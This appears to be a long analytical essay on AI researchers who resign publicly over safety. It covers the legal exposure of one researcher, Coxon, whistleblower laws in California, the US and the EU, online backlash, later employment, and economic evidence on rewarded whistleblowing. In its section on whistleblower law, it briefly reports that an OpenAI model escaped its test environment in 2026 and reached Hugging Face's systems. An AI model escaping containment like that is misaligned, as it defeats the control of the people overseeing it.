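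Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day Anthropic listed. The next obvious time to leave is after the 2026 results, when employees can sell a further 35% of their stock. Some will probably leave then because they no longer need to work, or because they want to start companies. A few may announce that they are leaving over safety. Relative to their wealth, those few will have given up less than Coxon did, even if the unvested shares they leave behind are worth more than his.

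## Legal risk, hostility and later employment

A researcher who has sold enough shares to live on can still lose a lot by leaving publicly. Their former employer may sue them, strangers may attack them online, and other companies may not hire them. These risks are harder to estimate than lost pay, and they depend much more on what the researcher says than on the decision to leave.

### What a former employer can sue over

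Employees of frontier AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements when they join, and these still bind them after they leave. An employer can sue someone who breaks one for breach of contract. It can also sue under trade-secret law, including the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which covers information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others do not know it. At an AI company, that could include training methods and unpublished test results. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot to a new job at OpenAI.

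The Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The immunity does not cover a post on X or a report about a danger that breaks no law.

Opinions and forecasts carry much less legal risk. To win a defamation case, a company would have to show that a statement of fact was false, and California lets defendants ask a court early on to dismiss weak suits over statements made in public debate. If Coxon revealed nothing confidential, as Krietzberg thought, Anthropic had little to sue him over unless he had promised not to criticise it. OpenAI once required people who left to make such a promise.

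The law therefore encourages critics to be vague. Coxon would have risked a lawsuit by publishing the emails or screenshots that Forlini wanted from him. Suppose half of the researchers who resign publicly have documents showing a specific failure. If four-fifths of those people would publish them, a researcher who resigns without publishing documents has a 17% chance of having them. If fear of a lawsuit means that only a fifth would publish, the chance is 44%, close to the original 50%. When critics fear a lawsuit, their not publishing documents is therefore weak evidence that they have none.

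### Why the law seldom protects a general warning

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to this in their 2024 open letter on the right to warn, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act does cover warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees.

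They apply this to the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen the escape and told a government body might not have been protected, because it is unclear whether anyone would have broken a law.

Coxon's warning was even further from what these laws cover. Whistleblower laws generally require a report of a particular offence or danger to someone who can investigate it, but Coxon warned the public about a race among several companies. He had also already resigned from the job that the laws are meant to protect.

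SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, goes further than most state laws. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a breach of the law's rules, such as a large developer not following its published safety framework. A researcher with a complaint like Leike's might now be able to make a protected report if OpenAI's priorities had led it to break its framework.

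Only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI worries that researchers will keep quiet because they cannot estimate harm so precisely, and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

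It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. Coxon reportedly worked on training models until a week before he resigned, so a court might have had to decide whether he was covered. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A California State Assembly paper lists the removal of contractors from the bill's protections among the changes made to it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for weakening the bill.

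The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Companies cannot use a contract to prevent such reports. But this section of the law does not mention journalists or the public, so it does not protect a public announcement of an exit.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show only that their report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. A suit for damages is a more serious threat to the company than a state fine, which can be at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large.

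Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, recorded no action after the bill was referred to committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The protections were still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

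The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. It would bar companies from blacklisting them or using confidentiality agreements against them for making protected reports. Someone who proved retaliation could get their job back and receive twice the pay they had missed.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares in such cases. This could matter more than any other detail to a frontier researcher. Someone with a salary of $400,000 and $1 million a year in shares loses $1.4 million in a year out of work. Double back pay would be $800,000 if a court counted only the salary, and $2.8 million if it counted the shares too. Other damages might make up some of the difference.

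Gitau and colleagues also object to a clause that protects reports of a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. An employer could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill does not protect immigration status either. A foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. The same deadline applies after a quiet resignation, but a public critic may find it harder to persuade a new sponsor in time.

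The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that it protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. SB 53 does not cover relatives, although LawAI notes that in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI.

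The directive protects people who go public if they have already made a report and nobody has dealt with it properly, usually within three months. It also protects people who go public at once if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would expose them to retaliation. They may reveal trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. National governments have put these rules into law in different ways, often making public disclosure a last resort.

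Insiders can also report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that people are protected from retaliation only if they have a contract under EU law, which few people at the companies' Californian headquarters are likely to have.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal Act | EU directive |
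|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not enacted as of August 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks only, and only some employees | Substantial and specific dangers | Generally not covered |
| Statements to the public | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in limited circumstances |

Koch co-wrote three of these analyses and founded AIWI, which campaigns for stronger laws, so those three may emphasize the gaps. But LawAI separately found the same narrow threshold and exclusion of contractors in California's law.

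Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, so a researcher who thinks Anthropic has misled investors about safety may be able to use it. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators' complaint that the government had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later extended the protection to employees of such subsidiaries.

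Even under a good law, an employee may struggle to prove why they lost their job. OpenAI fired Beiermeister within weeks of her objections to its plan for adult content, and she and the company still disagree about the reason. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. That would help people with a genuine grievance, though it could encourage an employee who expects to be fired to make a report first.

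Stronger protection would change which researchers resign publicly. Someone with evidence of a specific danger could report it and keep their job. The people who still left in protest would more often be those, like Coxon, who object to the race as a whole. Outsiders would then learn less from their departures about misconduct at a particular company.

### Free legal help

AIWI connects insiders with lawyers and support groups, and its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) refers readers to its list of lawyers who take AI cases without charge. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders find out whether a concern is justified by asking a panel of experts anonymous questions that reveal no confidential information. Another organisation, Psst, stores encrypted information in a digital "safe". Users can ask it to contact them only if other people come forward with similar concerns.

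Some critics had free legal help before these services became well known. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, was representing Kokotajlo and others without charge.

AIWI has close ties to the AI safety community. It did its research on whistleblower law with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a non-profit in the same field. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, runs the website that hosts Koivula and Koch's guide, and Koivula was a fellow there. However, lawyers who work for free bear much of the cost themselves.

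This help does little to reward public criticism, even when sympathisers provide it. Insiders can use it secretly, so it brings them no admiration, and a cautious lawyer will often advise them to say less. Third Opinion may also persuade someone that a worry is mistaken before they resign over it.

Free legal help removes only some of the risk. If defending a lawsuit cost $300,000, a free lawyer would save the researcher that amount, but would not pay the damages if they lost the case or replace several million dollars in lost shares. Free help is worth most to people who have documents to disclose, because they have the most to fear from a lawsuit. If it encourages them to come forward, outsiders will have documents to examine and won't have to rely only on a researcher's word.

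### The backlash against Coxon

Within two days of Coxon's resignation, people from several factions in AI were attacking him personally. Lambert wrote that they were scapegoating him over details of his X account and other personal matters. Those details might be relevant to his identity, but his employment was not in serious doubt after Anthropic colleagues backed up what he said. The details had no bearing on his argument about competition between the companies.

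Lambert also described an outpouring of support from better-established researchers who knew of Coxon and his intentions. Their opinion probably matters more to Coxon's career than the opinion of anonymous strangers, though a lot of abuse would still be unpleasant to read.

Some of his supporters suspected that the hostility was organised. Model Republic, a newsletter connected to a watchdog group called The Midas Project, analysed more than 10,000 posts and argued that political groups linked to the AI industry had amplified the backlash. One industry-backed political fund, Leading the Future, opposes strict AI regulation and began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the fund's existence does not show that it took part in the attacks on Coxon.

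Posts can show who joined in, when, and whether they used the same phrases, but they are weaker evidence of why. Someone who works for a group opposed to AI regulation would probably have disagreed with Coxon without being told to. To show that such groups amplified the backlash, an analyst would need to estimate how much smaller it would have been without them. The number of posts is a poor guide to this, because accounts linked to these groups could write only 5% of the posts and still supply most of the views if they had large followings.

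Payment is even harder to establish. The Midas Project's earlier investigation, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, found that one participant in a campaign against an AI bill recruited for Influenceable, a firm that pays people to post. It acknowledged that this was not a "smoking gun", because the same people may work for several firms or join a campaign unpaid. The same caution applies to the posts about Coxon.

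The Midas Project is also part of the critic network and has its own dispute with the industry. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the group for documents. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics, while the group regarded the subpoena as intimidation. Readers therefore have reason to examine the newsletter's evidence carefully, though its conclusion may still be right.

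Coxon could hardly have predicted the scale of the abuse, whoever was behind it, but the next researcher will expect some. Abuse may also deter sincere people more than insincere ones. A private person with a serious concern might leave quietly, while someone who enjoys attention may not mind a hostile crowd.

### Whether critics can work in the industry again

Some employees fear for their careers. Six of the 13 people who signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024 withheld their names, including all four signatories who then worked at OpenAI. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI, criticised the company's subpoenas to non-profits in a post that began, "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

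OpenAI did not fire him for it, and a few months later he became its chief futurist. Neel Nanda, who signed the right-to-warn letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, kept leading a research team there. Both men were senior, and neither had denounced his employer as reckless, so a junior researcher with a harsher message could not count on the same tolerance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had received a formal warning after sending the board a memo about poor security, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI had accused him of leaking information, and it denied that his concerns had led to his departure. He then started an investment fund, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025.

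Leike is the clearest example of a public critic whom another frontier company hired. California law made such a move easier because it does not enforce most noncompete agreements. But Leike had criticised only a rival of his new employer. Coxon criticises the whole industry, so no frontier company has an obvious reason to welcome him. He has not said he wants to return to one, so his case does not yet show whether he could.

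Many employers may be reluctant to hire critics even though a few critics have found new jobs. Suppose a well-qualified critic has five possible employers, and each independently has a 60% chance of rejecting them because of what they said. The critic would still have a 92% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.6⁵), but would have far less choice and a weaker position in negotiating pay. Employers that reject someone for criticising a competitor don't have to say so, which makes this kind of blacklisting very hard to detect.

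Critics who work outside the companies can still depend on them. Evaluators such as METR, which hired Benton and Engels, need access to the companies' models, and a company could in principle refuse to cooperate with an organisation that employed its critics. OpenAI offered Brundage's institute free use of its models, which suggests that companies will tolerate mild criticism.

Employees who expose corporate fraud seem to fare much worse. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names were public, 82% alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Some had to move to another industry or another town. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed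 accounting fraud at Xerox, said that his client would never again get a job in corporate America.

The 82% figure is based on the employees' own allegations and covers at most a few dozen people, since employees exposed only about a sixth of the frauds. It also leaves out employees whose managers quietly dealt with their concerns, because such cases rarely became public. The rate of retaliation against everyone who reported fraud could have been much lower.

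The figure is a poor guide to public exits for other reasons too. The fraud whistleblowers reported specific offences that could bring heavy fines for an employer and prison for its managers, who therefore had strong reasons to silence them. Coxon, by contrast, made a forecast that several of Anthropic's own staff endorsed. Many of the fraud whistleblowers had also wanted to keep their jobs, whereas a researcher who makes a public exit has chosen to leave. Counting that departure as harm would make the rate 100% by definition. It would be more useful to compare what the two groups were doing a few years later.

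By then, the researchers would probably be doing better, because Bingham had no equivalent of METR or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and accountants were easier to replace than people who can train or test frontier models. But a researcher who discloses evidence of a crime at an AI company would be in much the same position as the people Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, and might face much greater hostility from the industry than Coxon has.

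## What paid and protected whistleblowing shows about false alarms

The US government pays people who expose fraud against it, and economists have used these payments to study whether rewards bring out people with real information or encourage false alarms. No published study appears to have measured how attention and admiration affect resignations from AI companies. Beri and Baker (2026) report in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that there are only a few empirical studies even of whistleblowing in general. The closest evidence therefore mostly concerns people who reported lawbreaking to someone with the power to investigate it.

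### Larger rewards under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has defrauded it, for example by overbilling a public health programme. A successful whistleblower keeps 15–30% of the money recovered. Critics expect these payments to attract employees with a grudge or a weak case.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested this with 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. They used three appeals-court rulings that made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country, including one that let whistleblowers recover more than they had originally claimed. They compared changes in the courts bound by each ruling with changes in other courts over the same period.

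Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits in the affected courts. The Department of Justice, which investigates each suit before deciding whether to join it, spent 36.5% longer on the average case. The share of suits it joined rose by about 3.2 percentage points, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by about 3 points. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless suits, both shares should have fallen.

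Companies could still have faced slightly more unsuccessful suits, even if the average suit became slightly more credible. In the average court, 18.5% of suits settled. If a court went from 100 suits to 107 after a ruling, and 21.5% of those 107 settled, the number that didn't settle would rise from about 82 to 84.

A settlement is also an imperfect sign that the accusation was true. Some companies pay to end an expensive case, and some honest whistleblowers cannot prove what they saw. One of the three rulings stopped the Department from blocking settlements in cases it had not joined, which may have led to more settlements even if the cases were no stronger. The Department may also have worked harder in the affected courts. But the effects were much smaller for fraud suits that the Department brought without a whistleblower, so extra effort probably doesn't explain the whole change.

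Fewer than 30% of the suits settled, and in the 2019 version of the paper Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos worried that the programme encouraged many meritless allegations. Most accusations made under the programme may fail, even though a somewhat larger reward does not make the next one less reliable. But the rulings only increased a reward that was already large, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a reward is first introduced.

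The best evidence on whether rewards increase reporting is a comparison between industries. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, cite Dyck, Morse and Zingales's finding that employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds where the False Claims Act could reward them, compared with 14% elsewhere. Rewards therefore probably bring out more true reports, but these percentages cover only frauds that came to light, so they don't measure how many false reports come with them.

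Whistleblowers could expect to profit, on average, from suing. Dey and colleagues put the expected payment at about $140,000, multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by the average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's 20% share. Whistleblowers' incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower than those of similar colleagues, even ten years later. At $6,500 a year, the expected payment would cover more than 21 years of losses. The income figures are rough because they are based on typical incomes in the neighbourhoods where people lived. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, notes that rank-and-file employees bore most of the losses.

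Most whistleblowers received nothing because their suits did not settle, and those who succeeded waited about four years for the money. The average profit of $140,000 did not make false accusations attractive, because an employee with a false story would have to persuade investigators or a court and could expect far less.

Dey and colleagues found that about 30% of the suits by employees who had gone straight to outsiders ended in a settlement, compared with 25% of those by employees who had complained internally. Critics are often faulted for not raising a problem inside the company first, but if AI companies are similar, a researcher's failure to do so before resigning is poor evidence that the accusation is baseless.

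### Money and public approval in the laboratory

Butler and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of public admiration. They recruited 471 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and put most of them into firms of one manager and two employees. The manager could break the rules to earn more for the firm at the expense of six other participants, who played the public. Each of the 206 employees decided in advance whether to report a manager who did this.

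Reporting cost the employee $2.50, but in some sessions it earned a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. In some sessions, members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to an employee who reported. The experimenters also varied whether the public knew that the manager's conduct cost the public money. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| | No reward or public judgement | Reward only | Public judgement only | Both |
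|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

The prospect of public judgement increased reporting only when the public knew about the harm and the employee was also paid. In that case, the rate rose from 21% to 57%. Each percentage comes from only about 26 employees, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that a researcher who expects both praise and a new job may be more tempted to speak than the separate effects of each would imply.

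Employees also misjudged how the public would react. They were less willing to report under public judgement when the public did not know about the harm, apparently because they expected disapproval. But 72–78% of the public in those sessions sent smiling faces, compared with 39–63% when the public knew about the harm. A researcher's decision whether to resign publicly depends on the reception they expect, and they may be just as wrong about it.

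A smiling face from a stranger is a trivial reward compared with the attention Coxon received. More importantly, employees in the experiment could report only managers who had broken the rules, so nobody could make a false accusation. The experiment therefore shows how approval affects people's willingness to speak, but not whether it attracts liars.

Rewards can also make people less willing to report. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and offered some employees money for reporting absences. The offer could reduce reporting when employees had seen examples of the penalties their colleagues might face, because they disliked being paid to harm their colleagues. A researcher who still likes former colleagues might similarly dislike becoming famous for denouncing them.

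### What whistleblowers seem to want

To study motives directly, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and read interviews and news reports about each. At least 26 of the 30 appeared to have a moral motive, though many had other motives as well. Money played a part in eight cases and a grudge in at least ten. Beri and Baker found a desire for status in only one case, but could not tell in another ten.

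This does not rule out the minority of reward-seekers that matters in the toy model. If 5% of researchers would exit publicly whatever the company did, they would make up about a quarter of the exits from a poorly run company. A quarter of 30 cases is seven or eight, well within the range of one to eleven that Beri and Baker's figures allow. The lists also contain people whose accusations succeeded, so someone who invented a scandal for attention and was found out would probably not be on them.

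In a sample of well-known whistleblowers, speaking out harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Erin Brockovich, who helped expose water pollution by a California utility, received $2.5 million and still works as a clean-water activist. Her case shows that a career as a professional critic is possible outside AI too.

Legal protection can attract people with a private motive even when nobody pays them. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) describes work by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider on poorly performing employees who expect to be dismissed. If the law forbids dismissing whistleblowers, such an employee can invent a complaint to delay the dismissal. Protection then produces more reports but makes each one less credible. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that protection might start only after a court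 has judged the complaint.

Buccirossi and colleagues object that this work assumes courts decide immediately and nobody punishes false complaints. In reality, a case can take years, and an honest employee would have no protection in the meantime. A modified form of the worry still applies to public exits, because a researcher who is about to be dismissed gives up little by resigning first and citing safety. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask whether the person could have stayed.

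### How rewarded reports stay honest

Buccirossi and colleagues' model shows why a large reward need not produce false reports. Suppose a court confirms a true accusation with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*. A confirmed accusation earns the reward *R*, and a rejected one brings a penalty *f*. An employee with a true accusation expects *aR* − (1 − *a*)*f*, while one with a false accusation expects *bR* − (1 − *b*)*f*. The difference between the two expected payoffs is (*a* − *b*)(*R* + *f*).

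For example, suppose the court confirms 70% of true accusations and 10% of false ones, the reward for a confirmed accusation is $1 million, and the penalty for an unconfirmed one is $500,000. An honest employee expects to gain $550,000 by reporting, while a dishonest one expects to lose $350,000. If the reward doubled, the dishonest employee would still expect to lose $250,000.

If employers retaliate against anyone who reports, the reward has to be larger to bring honest employees forward. In the simplest version of the model, a reward that exceeds the penalty by twice the cost of retaliation is enough to separate honest from dishonest employees. For example, if retaliation costs $200,000, a reward $400,000 larger than the penalty is enough.

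All of this depends on the court being able to tell true accusations from false ones. If it can't, *a* equals *b* and the difference disappears, however large the reward and the penalty are. The accused company also has less reason to behave well. Suppose a confirmed accusation costs it $10 million, and employees accuse it whatever it does. If it expects to pay $7 million when guilty and $1 million when innocent, behaving well saves it $6 million. If the court can't tell guilt from innocence, the company expects to pay the same amount either way, so behaving well saves it nothing.

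The process for filing under the False Claims Act would frustrate a whistleblower who mainly wanted an audience. Whistleblowers have to file in secret, and most cases stay secret for about two years while the government investigates. A judge can dismiss the case if the whistleblower discusses it publicly during that time. The Act also bars claims that repeat an earlier lawsuit or that someone has already made public.

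The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays for tips about securities fraud. People must submit tips under penalty of perjury, and the SEC pays only if it takes successful action. It received about 24,980 tips in 2024 and made awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. Those awards may relate to tips from earlier years, so the figures don't give a success rate, but most tips clearly earn nothing. Sending a tip also demands much less of a person than bringing a lawsuit or leaving a job. The SEC can tolerate thousands of useless tips because its staff examine them privately before they harm anyone.

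Outright fraud seems uncommon in these programmes. FREE Policy Briefs reports only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reporting in the United States, though some lies may have gone undetected. But penalties for lying do little to prevent honest mistakes. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who thinks perjury rules prevent most fabrication but that a large bounty could lead people "to view honest conduct as suspicious". Admiration could affect an AI researcher in the same way, since someone who spends time among a company's critics may start to see ordinary commercial decisions as reckless.

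### How a public exit compares

| | False Claims Act lawsuit | Public exit |
|---|---|---|
| First audience | A court and the government, in secret | Journalists and the public |
| Who checks the claim | Government investigators, who can demand records | Anyone interested, usually without access to records |
| What earns the reward | Money recovered from the company | Attention to the announcement |
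| When the reward comes | About four years after filing, on average | Often within hours |
| New information | Required | Optional |
| Penalty for lying | Possible prosecution or lawsuit | Lost reputation, and sometimes a lawsuit |
| Penalty for an honest mistake | No payment after years of effort | Lost reputation, if the mistake becomes clear |

In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, immediate applause is worth the same to honest and dishonest people, because it arrives before anyone has checked the accusation. If applause worth $400,000 were added to the example above, the honest employee would expect to gain $950,000 and the dishonest one $50,000, so lying would become profitable even with the same court and penalty. Dey and colleagues' finding that larger rewards did not make suits less reliable is therefore weak evidence about the effects of immediate attention.

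Jobs and grants are harder to classify. They come later than attention, and funders can examine a person's work first, as Kokotajlo's donors could after *AI 2027*. But a good forecast or research project does not confirm what its author said about a former employer, so someone could make an unfair accusation and still deserve funding for excellent work done afterwards.

The evidence from paid whistleblowing applies best to accusations about past events, such as Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities. Even then, authorities may have no reason to investigate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 now covers such breaches by large developers, so a reward for confirmed reports of them could work much like those under the False Claims Act.

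Losing reputation is a weak penalty for a wrong forecast if nobody can soon show that the forecast was wrong. Suppose an insincere researcher values the praise for a warning at $100,000 and would lose $300,000 worth of reputation if events clearly refuted it. If the chance of a clear refutation is 50%, the expected loss is $150,000 and the researcher would keep quiet. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $60,000 and the researcher would issue the warning.

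An accusation may still need checking even when several people make it. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) uses a theoretical model of abuse and its victims to show that reports can become almost uninformative when a conviction carries a very heavy punishment. Each victim becomes more willing to report if they expect others to, so the reports partly reflect those expectations. Researchers who denounce the same company within a few days may also be responding to each other, especially if they think only a large group can force it to change.

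Outsiders can learn something from accusations that nobody can verify. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show that an authority can estimate limits on how much corruption there is, even when the people reporting it have different motives and no hard evidence. To do this, the authority must not react fully to each report, because a predictable reaction would reveal who had complained and invite retaliation. An AI regulator could apply this by inspecting some companies at random as well as those that insiders had accused. Journalists cannot use this method with a public resignation, because everyone already knows who made the accusation.

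The evidence that compensation brings informed people forward probably applies to AI companies. Researchers there could also lose their careers by reporting a problem, and a job offer elsewhere reduces that loss whether or not anyone has confirmed their claims. Butler and colleagues' results suggest that such an offer may matter more than praise alone. But studies of rewards for true reports cannot show how many false alarms such offers would produce among researchers whose claims nobody checks.

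Rewarding only confirmed claims would not work for the most extreme warnings, such as predictions of human extinction, because a researcher who was right would never collect the reward. The AI safety community could instead reward accurate predictions about smaller events along the way, such as whether a company drops a particular safety test before its next release. Outsiders could check those predictions within months, and a researcher who expected them to fail would have less to gain by making them.

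## The argument that community rewards weaken the signal

Nobody can yet check most of what Coxon predicted, so many of his critics have examined him instead. Some think he wanted fame or a new career. Others point out that he already belonged to the movement most worried about AI, and still others believe activists staged his exit. Any one of these accusations could be true even if the others are false.

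The case against Coxon comes mostly from commentators, government officials and a developer of a rival kind of AI. Few of his critics work at a frontier AI company, and no executive at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have publicly accused him of seeking attention. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. Paddo also found no original source for a widely shared quotation in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, supposedly called Coxon's posts "outlandish".

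### Fame and a new career

Before September 2026, hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon. That month, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, listed coverage of him in Variety, TIME, NBC News and Fox. Its headline claimed that only a few people gain from hysteria about AI.

Ben Goertzel helped popularise the term AGI and leads a project trying to build it. On 15 September, Goertzel (2026) noted in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had told TIME he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Goertzel concluded that, by Coxon's own account, his agenda was advocacy.

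This accusation can matter even if Coxon did not lie. An undecided researcher may find a frightening forecast more convincing when believing it leads to interviews or an organisation of their own, and may never notice that this influenced them. Colleagues who had the same doubts but did not want publicity would stay, so the people who spoke out would be a misleading sample of those who know the company.

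However, a motive cannot make a checkable claim false. If someone who wants fame says that a company skipped a safety test in March, the test records will show whether it did. Motive matters when outsiders have only the person's word. The accusation is therefore stronger against Coxon's forecast about Anthropic than against Leike's account of OpenAI's priorities.

Coxon's posts contained one claim that others could check. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tried to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. The presenter read out this passage in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Colleagues who had never heard such talk could have said so, but several publicly voiced the same fear.

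In the same broadcast, Ramkumar, who wrote the Wall Street Journal's exclusive, said Coxon's departure counted against the suspicion of self-interest, since Coxon did not necessarily have anything to gain from regulation. That is a good answer to people who think Coxon was promoting his employer, but not to those who think he was promoting himself.

Coefficient Giving, the community's largest funder, also has a financial reason to want AI companies to do well. Four days before Coxon resigned, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the funder's next $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. A researcher who damaged Anthropic's share price could therefore reduce the money available for grants. One resignation would probably have little effect on the share price, and grantmakers may ignore it. But the funder has no obvious financial reason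 to reward attacks on AI companies.

### Beliefs he already held

Goertzel mainly objects that Coxon was worried about AI long before he worked on it. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" for people who want to change how politics works. The college has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds.

Goertzel also cites research by the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits. The group reportedly found that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot currently confirm the award.

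He thinks Coxon was following 80,000 Hours' longstanding advice to take a job at a leading AI company and change it from within. On this view, Coxon interpreted what he saw at OpenAI and Anthropic according to beliefs he already had. Outsiders could then learn from his resignation what he thought in 2021, but not how either company behaved in 2026.

This is the critics' best argument against treating his exit as evidence of misconduct. A committed pessimist is more likely than a colleague to leave even a well-run company, which lowers the likelihood ratio, as in the toy model. But Coxon's pessimism does not make him less sincere, and Goertzel considers his fears heartfelt. Evidence that he is an ideologue also counts against the claim that he is an opportunist, because if he already held these fears in 2021, when a researcher who resigned could not have expected such an audience, he did not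 invent them five years later to become famous.

His old beliefs also do not explain why he left when he did. Even if he was already worried in 2021, he went on to work at OpenAI for more than two years. Within a few months of moving to Anthropic, he had decided that no company could do this work safely. If he had joined the industry to change it from within, he gave up that chance by leaving. Presumably he no longer expected to succeed, most likely because of his experience inside the companies.

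Goertzel also objects that Coxon did not present himself as someone with this background. But a researcher who changes employers for the sake of safety is not claiming to have had no earlier concerns. Early news reports would still have been more informative if they had mentioned Newspeak House, because readers could have seen the resignation as the result of years of worry rather than a sudden change of mind.

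If the scholarship was real, it came four years before the resignation and was worth $20,159, less than three weeks' pay at a salary of $400,000 a year. It is hard to see how anyone could have made it conditional on a resignation that far in the future.

Ties to effective altruism are also common among people who stay. Many of the movement's adherents work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*).

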